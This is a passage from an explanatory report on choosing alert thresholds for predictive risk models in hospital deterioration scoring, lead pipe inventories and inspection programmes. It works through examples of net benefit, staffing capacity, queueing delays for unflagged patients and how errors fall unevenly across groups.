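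B is the benefit of the examination, which is usually much smaller than the value of saving a life. If early examination saves one in ten deteriorating patients, B is a tenth of what it would be if all of them were saved. The rule also uses the same B for everyone, so a doctor following it in the earlier four-patient example would still go to the patient with advanced cancer.

The rule also requires probabilities, and scores such as the Epic Deterioration Index are not probabilities. Before applying the rule to such a score, a hospital has to group past patients by score and calculate what share of each group deteriorated.

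Vickers and Elkin (2006) turned the same reasoning into a measure for comparing models and thresholds, which they called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients and pₜ the threshold probability. The last fraction equals H/B, so at a threshold of 5% each false positive cancels out one nineteenth of a true positive. Multiplying the result by n gives a number of cases. A hospital with a net benefit of 15 cases a day is as well off as one that finds 15 real cases a day with no needless examinations.

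### Fifty examinations a day

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on one day, 30 of whom are deteriorating, as in the report's first example, and staff can carry out 50 extra examinations a day. The hospital is considering two thresholds for the same model. The lower one, used in that example, has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The higher one has 50% sensitivity and 96.5% specificity. Clinicians have agreed that finding a real case is worth 19 needless examinations.

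| Policy | Examinations | Cases found | Needless examinations | Net benefit, in cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, all alerts answered | 66.5 | 18 | 48.5 | 15.4 |
| Higher threshold, all alerts answered | 49 | 15 | 34 | 13.2 |
| Lower threshold, 50 alerts answered at random | 50 | 13.5 | 36.5 | 11.6 |
| Everyone examined | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | −21.1 |

The lower threshold would catch about 2.2 more cases a day than the higher one if staff could answer every alert, but it produces about 67 alerts a day and they can answer only 50. If nurses answer whichever alerts they happen to see, the result is worse than with the higher threshold. With its present staff, the hospital should therefore use the higher threshold, although it will miss those 2.2 cases a day because of the limit on capacity.

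That is an argument for hiring. Moving to the lower threshold would add about 17.5 examinations a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take just under six hours, less than one nurse's shift. If the clinicians included the cost of a nurse's time when they settled on 19, the gain of 2.2 cases already accounts for it. If they considered only the disturbance to patients, the hospital still has to subtract the nurse's salary from that gain.

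The argument does not depend much on the exact ratio. The 17.5 extra patients include three real cases, so their average risk is about 17%, and the lower threshold is better as long as finding a case is worth more than about five needless examinations. It may still be too high, because some of the patients it leaves out could have a risk above 5%.

### Better predictions or more staff

The hospital could also find the three extra cases by using a better model. If a new model found 18 cases in 50 examinations instead of 15 in 49, the net benefit would be 16.3 cases a day, slightly more than from hiring. The better use of money depends on what each option costs and how much it can achieve.

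*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) mathematically compares expanding capacity with improving prediction. In its model, an agency can help only a fraction of the population and picks the people it predicts will benefit most. The paper defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the ratio is 3, the extra capacity achieves three times as much as the better prediction, so it is the better investment unless it costs more than three times as much.

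In Perdomo's simplest model, the benefits of help follow a bell curve, and a small increase in α, the share of people who can be helped, achieves roughly γ/α times as much as an equal increase in γ. Here γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, and γ² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Adding capacity therefore matters more when capacity is scarce. For example, if an agency can help 1% of people, its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with actual benefit, and the average person gains little from the help, raising capacity to 2% achieves about 16 times as much as raising the correlation to 0.21.

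That comparison overstates the advantage of capacity because it sets a doubling of the programme against a 5% improvement in the correlation. Under the same formula, 10% more capacity adds about 9% to the total benefit, and a 10% higher correlation adds 10%. The case for capacity is stronger where most people gain from the help, since even those the model wrongly picks then benefit. But the ratio alone does not show that hiring is the better investment, so Perdomo combines it with the cost of each option.

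In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied what share of the people in most need an agency will reach, which is closer to the question a hospital ward or an inspection department faces. In their model, better prediction makes the most difference when the existing predictions explain almost none of the variation in need or almost all of it. In between, adding a percentage point of capacity usually raises the share reached by more than explaining another percentage point of the variation does. This holds, for example, when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can see no more people than there are in that group.

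They tested the theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a machine-learning model to predict how long each would be out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment. An office that interviewed the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that interviewed 25% would have reached 56%. Reaching three-quarters would have meant interviewing about 40% of jobseekers.

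Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the people in most need. An office could make up the difference with extra interviews, and its managers could compare the cost of those interviews with the cost of running the complicated model. A hospital or city can do the same calculation with its own records, without assuming a bell curve.

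Both papers assume that helping the wrong person does little or no harm. This assumption is reasonable for a job interview and nearly as reasonable for a nurse's visit, but less so for digging up someone's garden to inspect a pipe. Perdomo explicitly excludes cases such as invasive medical tests, where a better prediction also spares people a test that could hurt them.

An agency can also check some people's true need before it hands out help, though *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) finds diminishing returns to these checks. Another choice is whether to select individuals or whole units, such as neighbourhoods. In a model by Shirali and colleagues, described in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), selecting individuals does better only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. A city with few inspectors and very uneven districts might therefore do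 as well by concentrating on its worst districts, if it knows which they are.

One deterioration score suggests that better prediction can still help hospitals considerably. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of eCART, which estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or going to intensive care within 24 hours. The older version uses logistic regression. The newer one uses gradient-boosted trees, 97 variables and data from 901,491 hospital stays. At its moderate threshold, the older version flagged 37% of the readings that came within a day of such an event. The newer version would have caught roughly 47% with the same number of flags, judging from its results at two nearby thresholds.

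That is about a quarter more, and the ward in the example needs only a fifth more. However, in the largest of the three health systems, the older version had a slightly higher AUROC on past records (0.812 compared with 0.807), although the newer one did better there in a later live test.

### How two deterioration scores got their thresholds

The newer eCART score runs from 0 to 100, with thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. Churpek and colleagues tested these thresholds on 1.8 million stays at 21 hospitals, alongside the older eCART and two points systems, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The table counts each reading separately, and the median stay had 46 readings.

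| Score and its two thresholds | Moderate: sensitivity | Moderate: PPV | High: sensitivity | High: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, newer version (93, 97) | 51.8% | 9.0% | 38.6% | 14.2% |
| eCART, older version (21, 35) | 37.4% | 8.2% | 24.7% | 12.2% |
| NEWS (5, 7) | 49.7% | 5.4% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| MEWS (3, 4) | 38.9% | 5.7% | 22.6% | 10.4% |

At the moderate threshold, the newer eCART catches slightly more deterioration than NEWS with over a third fewer flags. The higher threshold lowers the newer eCART's sensitivity and shortens its median warning time from 16 hours to 5.

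The harm-based rule applies to the patients just above the threshold, so a hospital has to work out their risk separately. The PPV of 9% at a threshold of 93 is an average that includes the much sicker patients who score 97 or more. The published figures imply that only about 4% of readings between 93 and 96 came within a day of a death or a transfer to intensive care. Under the 19-to-1 weighting, those readings would not quite justify an examination, so 93 would be slightly too low for a hospital that has settled on a 5% risk.

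Using two thresholds makes sense if the responses differ. A quick check by the ward nurse uses fewer resources than calling out an emergency team, so its H is smaller and its threshold should be lower.

The researchers who developed and tested eCART call its thresholds "commonly used", and their paper's main text gives no other reason for them. That description fits NEWS better than a new version of a model. On past records, the scores had a mean of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 29, as they would if each score were roughly a percentile. If so, a threshold of 93 flags about the top 7% of readings, which makes it closer to a capacity rule than to a judgement about harm. The US Food and Drug Administration based its clearance of eCART on the paper's results, so a buyer may well take the thresholds as settled, but a hospital with few night nurses has good reason to reconsider them.

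Wrightington, Wigan and Leigh Teaching Hospitals, an English hospital trust, has published more of its reasoning. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the trust's staff built for their own wards. The national standard in England is NEWS2, a later version of NEWS, in which a score of 7 triggers an emergency response. The team found that a score of 20 on their model performed about as well as a 7 on NEWS2. They then chose much higher thresholds, 50 for an amber alert and 80 for a red one, to make alerts more precise and reduce the burden on staff.

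Staff can see who chose the model's alert thresholds and why. In a test by Joshi and colleagues, 60% of red alerts were correct, compared with 16% of NEWS2 alerts. But the share of correct alerts cannot determine a threshold by itself, because it usually keeps rising with the threshold until the model flags hardly anyone. Joshi and colleagues report that sensitivity remained comparable to NEWS2's, but they don't say how many missed patients they would accept for a given fall in false alarms. The comparison with NEWS2 that guided their choice also used a small sample, with three months of data on 2,577 patients, of whom about 49 deteriorated.

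### When a prediction decides whether to dig

A hospital that wrongly leaves a patient unflagged will have a new score for them within the hour, but a water company may never recheck a lead pipe it has classified as "not lead", so that error can last for decades.

Service lines are the pipes that connect buildings to the water main. Some are made of lead, which can stunt children's development. The Associated Press's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026) cites an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate that about four million American homes and businesses still have lead service lines. A federal rule of October 2024, the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, requires most water systems to replace their lead pipes within ten years, starting in November 2027. They must first find the pipes, but many old records are missing and digging is expensive, so some utilities use models that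 predict a pipe's material from facts such as the building's age. Flint, Michigan, used one to decide where to dig.

The EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (August 2026) recommends predictive models, including artificial intelligence, to avoid excavating at every home. In its simplest example, a utility inspects a random sample of the pipes whose material it doesn't know. If none is lead, the utility may classify all the rest as non-lead. It can also do this one neighbourhood at a time, where one builder put up the houses in the same period. If the sample contains lead, the utility has to divide the area differently or use another method.

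A prediction can also determine whether a utility must replace galvanised steel pipes. The rule requires utilities to replace any that are or ever were downstream of a lead pipe, because it treats them as a hazard too. Under the guidance, a utility may use a model to show that an area never had lead pipes, and can then leave the galvanised pipes there in the ground.

The guidance sets no probability below which a pipe counts as non-lead. The state drinking water agency must approve the method. It also sets the confidence level and margin of error, which determine how many pipes the utility must inspect. The guidance includes no request for states to publish their reasons. It is not legally binding, although the rule it explains is.

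After the prediction, utilities nationwide must check a random sample of the pipes they have classified as non-lead, according to an EPA fact sheet (2024). They may leave out pipes that records show to be newer than the local or federal lead ban, pipes already inspected at two points, and replacements for old lead or galvanised pipes. Pipes classified as non-lead only because of a model's prediction therefore stay in the pool. Utilities with fewer than 1,500 pipes in the pool must check 20% of them, and the rest must check between 322 and 384. Staff must see each pipe at two separate points.

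The fact sheet does not explain these numbers, but those for larger utilities match a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence. A sample this size is good at exposing a bad method but can easily miss the last few lead pipes. Suppose a utility has classified 8,000 pipes as non-lead and so has to check 371. If 160 of the 8,000 are lead, the sample will almost certainly include some, about seven on average. If only 16 are lead, the sample will miss them all nearly half the time. Even if the sample contains no lead pipes, there could still be about 60 among the 8,000.

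When a check finds lead, the utility must tell the state where the pipe is and how it came to be misclassified, correct the inventory and take any action the state requires. EPA advises utilities to work out whether the mistake was isolated or the method was at fault. If the method was at fault, some pipes may have to go back to "unknown". Most utilities have until the end of 2034 to complete the checks, only three years before the deadline for replacing their lead pipes, so a model's errors could go unnoticed for years.

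If a utility inspected pipes to test a model before November 2027, and the inspections were at least as strict as the rule requires, the state may waive the later round. This saves money without weakening the test, unless the utility also used those inspections to build the model, in which case the predictions will look good because the model learned from the same pipes.

The harm-based rule also applies here, with H as the cost of a needless dig and B as the benefit of finding a lead pipe. A utility that treats every pipe with less than a 10% chance of being lead as safe implies that finding a lead pipe is worth no more than nine needless digs. If finding one is worth 99 needless digs, the utility should dig wherever the chance is above 1%. Because the utility pays for the digging but residents bear the health risk, a utility that considered only its own costs would set the threshold too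 high. The state therefore has a good reason to set the threshold itself and publish it.

*EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that environmental groups are concerned the guidance offers utilities work-arounds that could delay replacement. The groups object to the guidance in general and do not single out predictive models. Without models, however, some pipes might go unidentified for longer. The Associated Press found that roughly 6,300 water systems, most of them very small, had still not submitted the inventory due in October 2024.

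The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, is also challenging the rule itself in court. It argues that the ten-year deadline is not feasible and that the EPA cannot make utilities replace the part of a pipe on private land. Associated Press' *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reports that the government is defending the rule. NRDC, an environmental group on the same side, gives the hearing date as 30 September 2026 in *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

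## Harm from missed cases, false alarms and longer waits

The errors a threshold produces affect different people. A deteriorating patient who gets no flag may be helped later than if the hospital had never used a model. A patient flagged by mistake may have unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. Because staff see flagged patients first, everyone else waits longer, including people who are seriously ill with something the model was not built to find.

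### When "not flagged" is read as "safe"

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flags 18 of the 30 who are deteriorating and misses the other 12, who are among the 934 unflagged patients. An unflagged patient's risk is therefore 1.3%, less than half the average of 3%. Nurses can reasonably worry slightly less about unflagged patients, but the danger is that they stop checking on them.

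Suppose nurses working without a model notice 15 of the 30 deteriorating patients in time. The table shows how many the hospital would find with a model if nurses responded to every flag but watched the other patients less closely.

| Share of unflagged cases that nurses still notice | Found, model with 60% sensitivity | Found, model with 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Half, as before | 24 | 19.5 |
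| One in five | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| None | 18 | 9 |

With the more sensitive model, the hospital always finds more than 15 cases. With the less sensitive one, it finds fewer than before if nurses notice less than about 29% of the unflagged cases. That model's sensitivity of 30% is within the range that Edelson and colleagues found for ward scores at a strict threshold. The example may exaggerate the loss, because nurses and models both rely on vital signs, so a patient the model misses is probably hard for a nurse to spot too.

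Patients the model misses can be worse off even when more patients are found overall. If nurses notice one in five unflagged cases, the more sensitive model raises the total found by about five, but the 12 patients it misses have a 20% chance of being noticed, down from 50%.

A study in Singapore provides some indirect evidence that people spend less time on cases that software labels normal. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays from a list that software had sorted by urgency, this time with a tool that drafted the reports. The median time to read and report fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays classed as normal, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 for critical ones.

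Radiologists may need only twelve seconds to read a normal X-ray when software has already drafted the report. In the study, they removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases but added one it had not flagged in only 3%. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show whether the faster reading missed anything.

A hospital can test for false reassurance directly if it first runs its model silently, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. Staff see no alerts during this period, so the absence of one can't reassure them, but the stored scores still show which patients the model would have missed. The hospital can then compare how quickly staff responded to those patients with how quickly they respond to missed patients once the alerts are live. If the second group waits longer and nothing else has changed, the model is probably the cause.

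A low rank on an inspection list delays the visit, even if it reassures no one. When a model classifies a water pipe as non-lead, residents who hear that their pipe is safe may also stop filtering their water.

### Tests, antibiotics and repeat visits

At the threshold of 25 that Tuttle and colleagues used at Tufts, Epic's sepsis model would flag about 140 of every 1,000 hospital stays. About 20 of those patients would have sepsis and 120 would not. Clinicians at Tufts could not see the scores, so the alerts harmed nobody there. Suppose doctors elsewhere responded to the alerts by giving antibiotics to one in ten of the 120 patients without sepsis, none of whom would otherwise have received them. Those 12 patients would risk an allergic reaction or a gut infection for no benefit, and the extra antibiotics would encourage resistant bacteria.

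Doctors would have treated many of the 20 correctly flagged patients anyway, so comparing all 20 with those 12 would overstate the model's benefit. If doctors had already recognised sepsis in 15 of the 20, the alerts have brought earlier treatment to five patients and needless courses of antibiotics to 12. That could still be worthwhile, since sepsis kills and most courses of antibiotics do no lasting damage, but the decision is much closer than it looks from the accuracy figures.

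The harm also depends on what an alert triggers. A nurse's visit takes a few minutes and disturbs the patient's sleep, while an automatic order for antibiotics exposes the patient to a drug. It makes sense to start with the least harmful check that could rule the problem out.

The harm to a site depends on whether the model's mistakes are random or persistent. Random mistakes send inspectors to different clean restaurants each year. But many of the facts that models use, such as the neighbourhood or the type of licence, hardly change, so the same clean restaurant can be near the top of the list every time. If each visit to a well-run kitchen has a 10% chance of producing a citation, a restaurant inspected four times a year has a 34% chance of at least one citation that year, compared with 10% for a restaurant inspected once. If it is cited, its score rises, which makes the original mistake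 look justified.

### How reordering changes the wait

Queueing theory shows how much longer everyone else waits. In this example, one examiner sees patients who arrive at random. Examination times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long) with an average of 10 minutes. The examiner is busy 80% of the time and finishes each examination before starting another.

If the examiner is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait under first come, first served is:

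W = 10 × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes

If the examiner instead takes flagged patients first, and a fraction f of patients are flagged, the average waits become:

flagged: W(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρf)

not flagged: W / (1 − ρf)

| Share flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10% | 8.7 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 40 minutes |
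| 40% | 11.8 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Everyone | 40 minutes | – | 40 minutes |

An unflagged patient waits for the people already in the queue and for any flagged patients who arrive in the meantime. The average wait across all patients stays at 40 minutes because reordering the queue does not make the examiner work faster. A second examiner would cut the average to about 2 minutes.

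False positives lengthen the wait for every missed case because f includes everyone flagged, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 10% of patients are real cases and the model has 80% sensitivity.

| Specificity | Share flagged | Wait, cases flagged | Wait, cases missed | Average, all real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.5% | 8.9 minutes | 44.4 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| 75% | 30.5% | 10.6 minutes | 52.9 minutes | 19.0 minutes |

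The model misses the same patients in both rows, but at the lower specificity they wait 8.5 minutes longer because more people with nothing wrong are seen before them. In both rows, the average wait for real cases, shown in the last column, is still below the 40 minutes they would wait without the model. A hospital that checks only this average won't notice that the missed cases wait longer than they would have without the model.

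These figures assume that a false alarm takes no longer to examine than any other case. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025), a mathematical model of software that sorts scans for radiologists, assumes that correcting a wrong result takes extra time, because the radiologist has to review the scan carefully and document the right diagnosis. If each false alarm in the second row took 12 minutes instead of 10, the examiner would be busy 84% of the time. Missed cases would then wait 74 minutes instead of 53, because small amounts of extra work cause long delays when staff are already busy.

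In a quiet clinic, reordering does little good or harm. If the examiner is busy half the time, then without a model everyone waits 10 minutes, and flagging 10% of patients adds about half a minute for the rest. If work arrives faster than staff can do it, flagged cases can still get prompt attention, but the wait for everyone else grows without limit. Chicago's food inspectors were closer to the second situation in 2015, when they could not complete the required inspections.

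### Reordered reading lists in radiology

Radiologists traditionally read scans in roughly the order they arrive. Triage software checks each new scan for a specific emergency, such as a stroke, and moves scans that appear to show it to the front of the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such products, and its scientists have studied how they affect waiting times.

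Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes per scan. Unlike the examiner in the example, this radiologist stops reading whenever a flagged scan arrives and returns to the interrupted scan later. One scan in ten shows the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%. The software saves patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average, out of the 40 they would otherwise wait. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a saving of "about an hour" for almost the same settings, which is impossible when the original wait is 40 minutes.)

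Under the model's assumptions, that average combines waits of about 2 minutes for patients whose disease the software detects and about 50 minutes for the 5% it misses. To estimate the effect on health, the paper uses an estimate that 3.9% of stroke patients end up less disabled for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated. If delays do as much harm as equal time savings do good, and faster reading speeds up treatment by the same amount, then among 1,000 stroke patients about 94 would end up less disabled because of the software, and about one would end up more disabled because of the extra delay.

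Patients with other emergencies do not get that benefit. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) added them to the model. In its first simulation, the software looks for a blocked brain artery, and other patients in the same queue have a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer lining. Each scan takes 30 minutes to read.

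As the researchers lowered the software's threshold for flagging a scan, the software saved more time for patients with a blocked artery, until it wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that point, patients with a haemorrhage waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without the software. When the researchers lowered the threshold further, false alarms reduced the time saved for patients with a blocked artery, and the extra wait for those with a haemorrhage rose to about 50 minutes.

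At the accuracy typical of FDA-cleared products, the delay is much smaller. If a radiologist finishes each scan before starting the next, the formula above, with the study's inputs, shows that flagging shortens the average wait for patients with a blocked artery by about 87 minutes. Unflagged patients, who would have waited two hours anyway, wait about 6 minutes longer.

A hospital could buy a second program to find the subdural haemorrhages. In the simulation, this helped those patients and only slightly delayed the ones with a blocked artery. But when the researchers added patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, another emergency involving bleeding around the brain, the two programs together delayed them significantly. These patients can benefit if the subdural haemorrhage program is inaccurate, because it reads the same kind of scan and may flag theirs by mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues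 did not have the clinical data needed to confirm these results, which would have to show every condition in a reading queue and when each scan was opened.

Evidence from real hospitals mostly covers the patients who are meant to benefit. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compares 11,252 chest scans taken at an academic medical centre before and after it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time to a report on a scan that showed a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' queueing model predicted both results fairly well. It also predicted that with one more radiologist during working hours, the software would save almost no time.

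The comparison has weaknesses. The software arrived around the end of 2019, so the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed how the hospital worked. The researchers also had to exclude nearly a third of the original scans because staff had recorded an end time later than the radiologist's report.

The study did not measure delays to other patients, but they were probably tiny. Only about one in 200 of all the scans those radiologists read would have been flagged, which by the formula lengthens everyone else's wait by about 0.5%. A single program for a rare condition therefore delays other patients very little, but the delay grows as a hospital adds programs or lowers their thresholds.

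The size of the benefit varies across other studies. For lung clots, the studies that Thompson and colleagues list range from no significant change to a saving of 12 minutes. For clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons, one study reported that the median time fell from 7,772 minutes, or more than five days, to 148. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a hospital where the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. The largest savings seem to come in queues where scans used to wait longest, which are also where being pushed back could harm an unflagged patient most.

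Reporting times also depend on how the software alerts staff. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, another 2026 review, summarises an analysis of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut reporting times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification. According to the review, how to handle real cases that the software moves down the list is an open question.

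In the Singapore study, the average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone could not have produced both reductions. The drafting tool also cut the time needed for each report, so the whole list moved faster. The times leave out any delay between the X-ray and the start of the session, so they don't measure how long patients waited. Still, the result suggests that pairing reordering with something that saves staff time could protect the people at the back of a queue.

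### Which groups bear the errors

A single threshold can miss far more cases in one group than in another, even if the model's probabilities are correct for both. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of 2%, 10% or 30%, and the hospital flags only those at 30%.

| Predicted risk | Older patients | Cases among them | Younger patients | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 900 | 18 |
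| 10% | 300 | 30 | 80 | 8 |
| 30% (flagged) | 200 | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 32 |

The model flags 60 of the 100 cases among older patients, a sensitivity of 60%, but only 6 of the 32 among younger ones, or 19%. The PPV is 30% for both groups. Sensitivity differs because serious illness is rarer among the young, so fewer of them score above the threshold and a larger share of their cases occur among people who looked healthy. Real results can follow the same pattern, as at Tufts, where sensitivity was 35% for patients under 34 and 67% for those over 69. Older patients, however, get more of the false alarms. In the example, the model wrongly flags 16% of older patients who are not cases, compared with 1.4% of younger ones.

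The hospital could raise sensitivity among younger patients to 44% by flagging those with a 10% risk. That would take 80 more examinations and find eight more cases. But 300 older patients with the same risk would still not be examined, which is hard to justify to them. Under the harm-based rule, the hospital should use different thresholds only if an examination does more good, or less harm, in one group than in the other. Someone might argue that younger patients have more years of life to lose, though many people would object to ranking patients that way.

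Mayson, in an article on risk assessment in criminal justice, argues that racial inequality comes from prediction itself, which uses the past to guess the future, rather than from the data or the algorithm. This is partly true here, because closing the gap in the table by adjusting a correct model would mean treating people at equal risk differently. However, better information could narrow the gap by moving more of the younger patients who are ill above the threshold. A better label can also remove much of the inequality when the existing one is a poor measure of what matters, as cost was of medical need.

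Errors can also depend on when and why a patient comes in. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 study of software that looks for bleeding in the brain, found higher sensitivity in patients with neurological symptoms, higher specificity in patients with injuries, and somewhat worse performance on night shifts. Hospitals usually have fewer staff at night to catch the software's mistakes, so comparing its performance only by age, sex and race could overlook an important group, the patients seen at night.

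### Water pollution and the choice of target

In environmental inspections, errors harm the people who live near the sites. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, studied an EPA plan to halve the rate of serious Clean Water Act violations between 2019 and 2022. The agency had asked university researchers to explore how machine learning could help. Benami and colleagues found that two choices affected which communities would get attention.

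The plan counted only facilities with individual permits, each written for one facility. It left out those with general permits, which cover many facilities doing similar work. States decide which kind to issue, so two similar sewage plants in different states could be treated differently. Stanford News (2021) reports that the plan left out about 40% of wastewater treatment plants. Benami and colleagues found that excluding facilities with general permits shifted protection away from areas with larger minority populations.

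The facilities left out had serious violations about as often as the rest, at roughly 30% in the 2018 financial year. But about nine in ten of their violations were failures to submit a pollution report. They held 57% of the permits but made up only 24% of the facilities recorded as discharging too much pollution. The omission therefore looks less serious, unless the missing reports would have revealed more pollution. Nobody can tell from the records, which is another example of the selective labels problem.

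The second choice was what to predict. Because the EPA wanted to lower the rate of violations, a model built for that would predict whether a facility was in serious violation, not by how much. Exceeding a limit by any amount four times in two consecutive quarters was enough to count as a serious violation. Among facilities with individual permits that were in serious violation and reported nitrogen discharges, the half closest to their limits accounted for only 1.8% of the total excess, measured as a percentage of each facility's limit. A single facility accounted for about 40%. Bringing any one of these facilities back within its limits would count equally towards the EPA's target.

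Benami and colleagues used past data to simulate priority lists for the last three months of 2019. The model that predicted violations gave higher priority to facilities in more rural and White areas than the model that predicted the size of the excess did. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), a paper on screening pollution reports, describes the difference as modest.

Neither model is obviously fairer. The percentage by which a plant exceeds its limit is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a small plant that discharges ten times its limit may do less damage than a large one that is 20% over. An EPA manager told to reduce the number of violators might choose the easy cases even without a model. But the model let the agency see the consequences of that target before the inspections took place, when it could still change the target.

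### Maximum waits, minimum visits and other ways in

A maximum wait, after which patients move to the front whatever their score, keeps unflagged patients from being overtaken indefinitely. Average waits understate the need for this limit. In the queue example, 24% of patients would wait more than an hour under first come, first served, and 7% would wait more than two hours. Both figures are higher for unflagged patients when flagged patients can go ahead of them.

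The waiting limit has to be long enough that most patients don't reach it. With a one-hour limit, at least a quarter of unflagged patients would be due to move to the front, and the queue would start to resemble first come, first served. A two-hour limit would affect far fewer patients and so delay flagged patients less. Another option is to raise everyone's priority gradually as they wait, much as Chicago's restaurant inspection model already does.

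For sites, the equivalent is a minimum inspection frequency. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, makes 600 visits a year and promises to visit each restaurant at least once every two years. Over two years, it needs 1,000 of its 1,200 visits to keep the promise, which leaves 200 for second visits to the riskiest restaurants. It can still use the model to choose which restaurants to visit first. If the city loses a fifth of its inspectors, it can make only 960 visits in two years and cannot keep the promise.

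Chicago had minimum inspection frequencies but missed them by a wide margin, so a required minimum does not protect anyone by itself. But the Inspector General could use the rules to count the missed inspections and estimate how many more inspectors the city needed. Without a required frequency, a low-ranked restaurant could go six years without a visit and not count as overdue. Minimum visits also provide fresh labels for low-ranked sites. But if visits are two years apart, a fault that starts at a random time and lasts until an inspector finds it exposes customers for a year on average.

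Hospitals can also let nurses move a patient to the front of the queue when they are concerned. In the queue example with 95% specificity, missed cases wait 44.4 minutes. Suppose nurses could give priority to 5% of patients, chosen from those the model had not flagged, and that these included half of the cases it had missed. The patients nurses chose would wait 9.3 minutes. The wait for patients prioritized by neither the model nor a nurse would rise by only about 2 minutes, to 46.5.

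Letting nurses give patients priority without a flag from the model seems the most worthwhile of the remedies for patients, but it relies on nurses noticing what the model misses. A nurse who takes the lack of a flag as reassurance won't raise the alarm, and if a hospital requires a high score before acting on a nurse's concern, this route still depends on the model. The hospital should also count how often nurses use it, because if they give priority to 30% of patients instead of 5%, the wait for everyone else rises to just over an hour.

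Complaints play a similar part for sites, but more of them come from some places than from others. *Automated Call for Action* cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of pollution complaints and the number of complaints varied with local income and internet access. A city that always puts complaints first would therefore take inspectors away from places where people complain less. Some complaints may also reflect prejudice, as with those about Asian restaurants. Reserving a fixed share of visits for complaints, and putting the most dangerous cases first within that share, would limit how much complaints can delay other inspections.

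## How clinicians and inspectors use the ranking

Hospitals and inspection departments usually leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. How well this works depends on what that person knows, how much time they have and what happens when they disagree with the model. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a nurse and a physician both consider a flagged patient before treatment begins. Restaurant inspectors in Boston could depart from the city's list and often did.

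### From a coloured card to a phone call

Duke began using a program called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The hospital's earlier warning system had produced so many alerts that staff tired of them, and it had not improved patients' outcomes. Sepsis Watch instead sends every alert to one nurse on the rapid response team, which deals with emergencies throughout the hospital. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, also has nurses screen alerts remotely.

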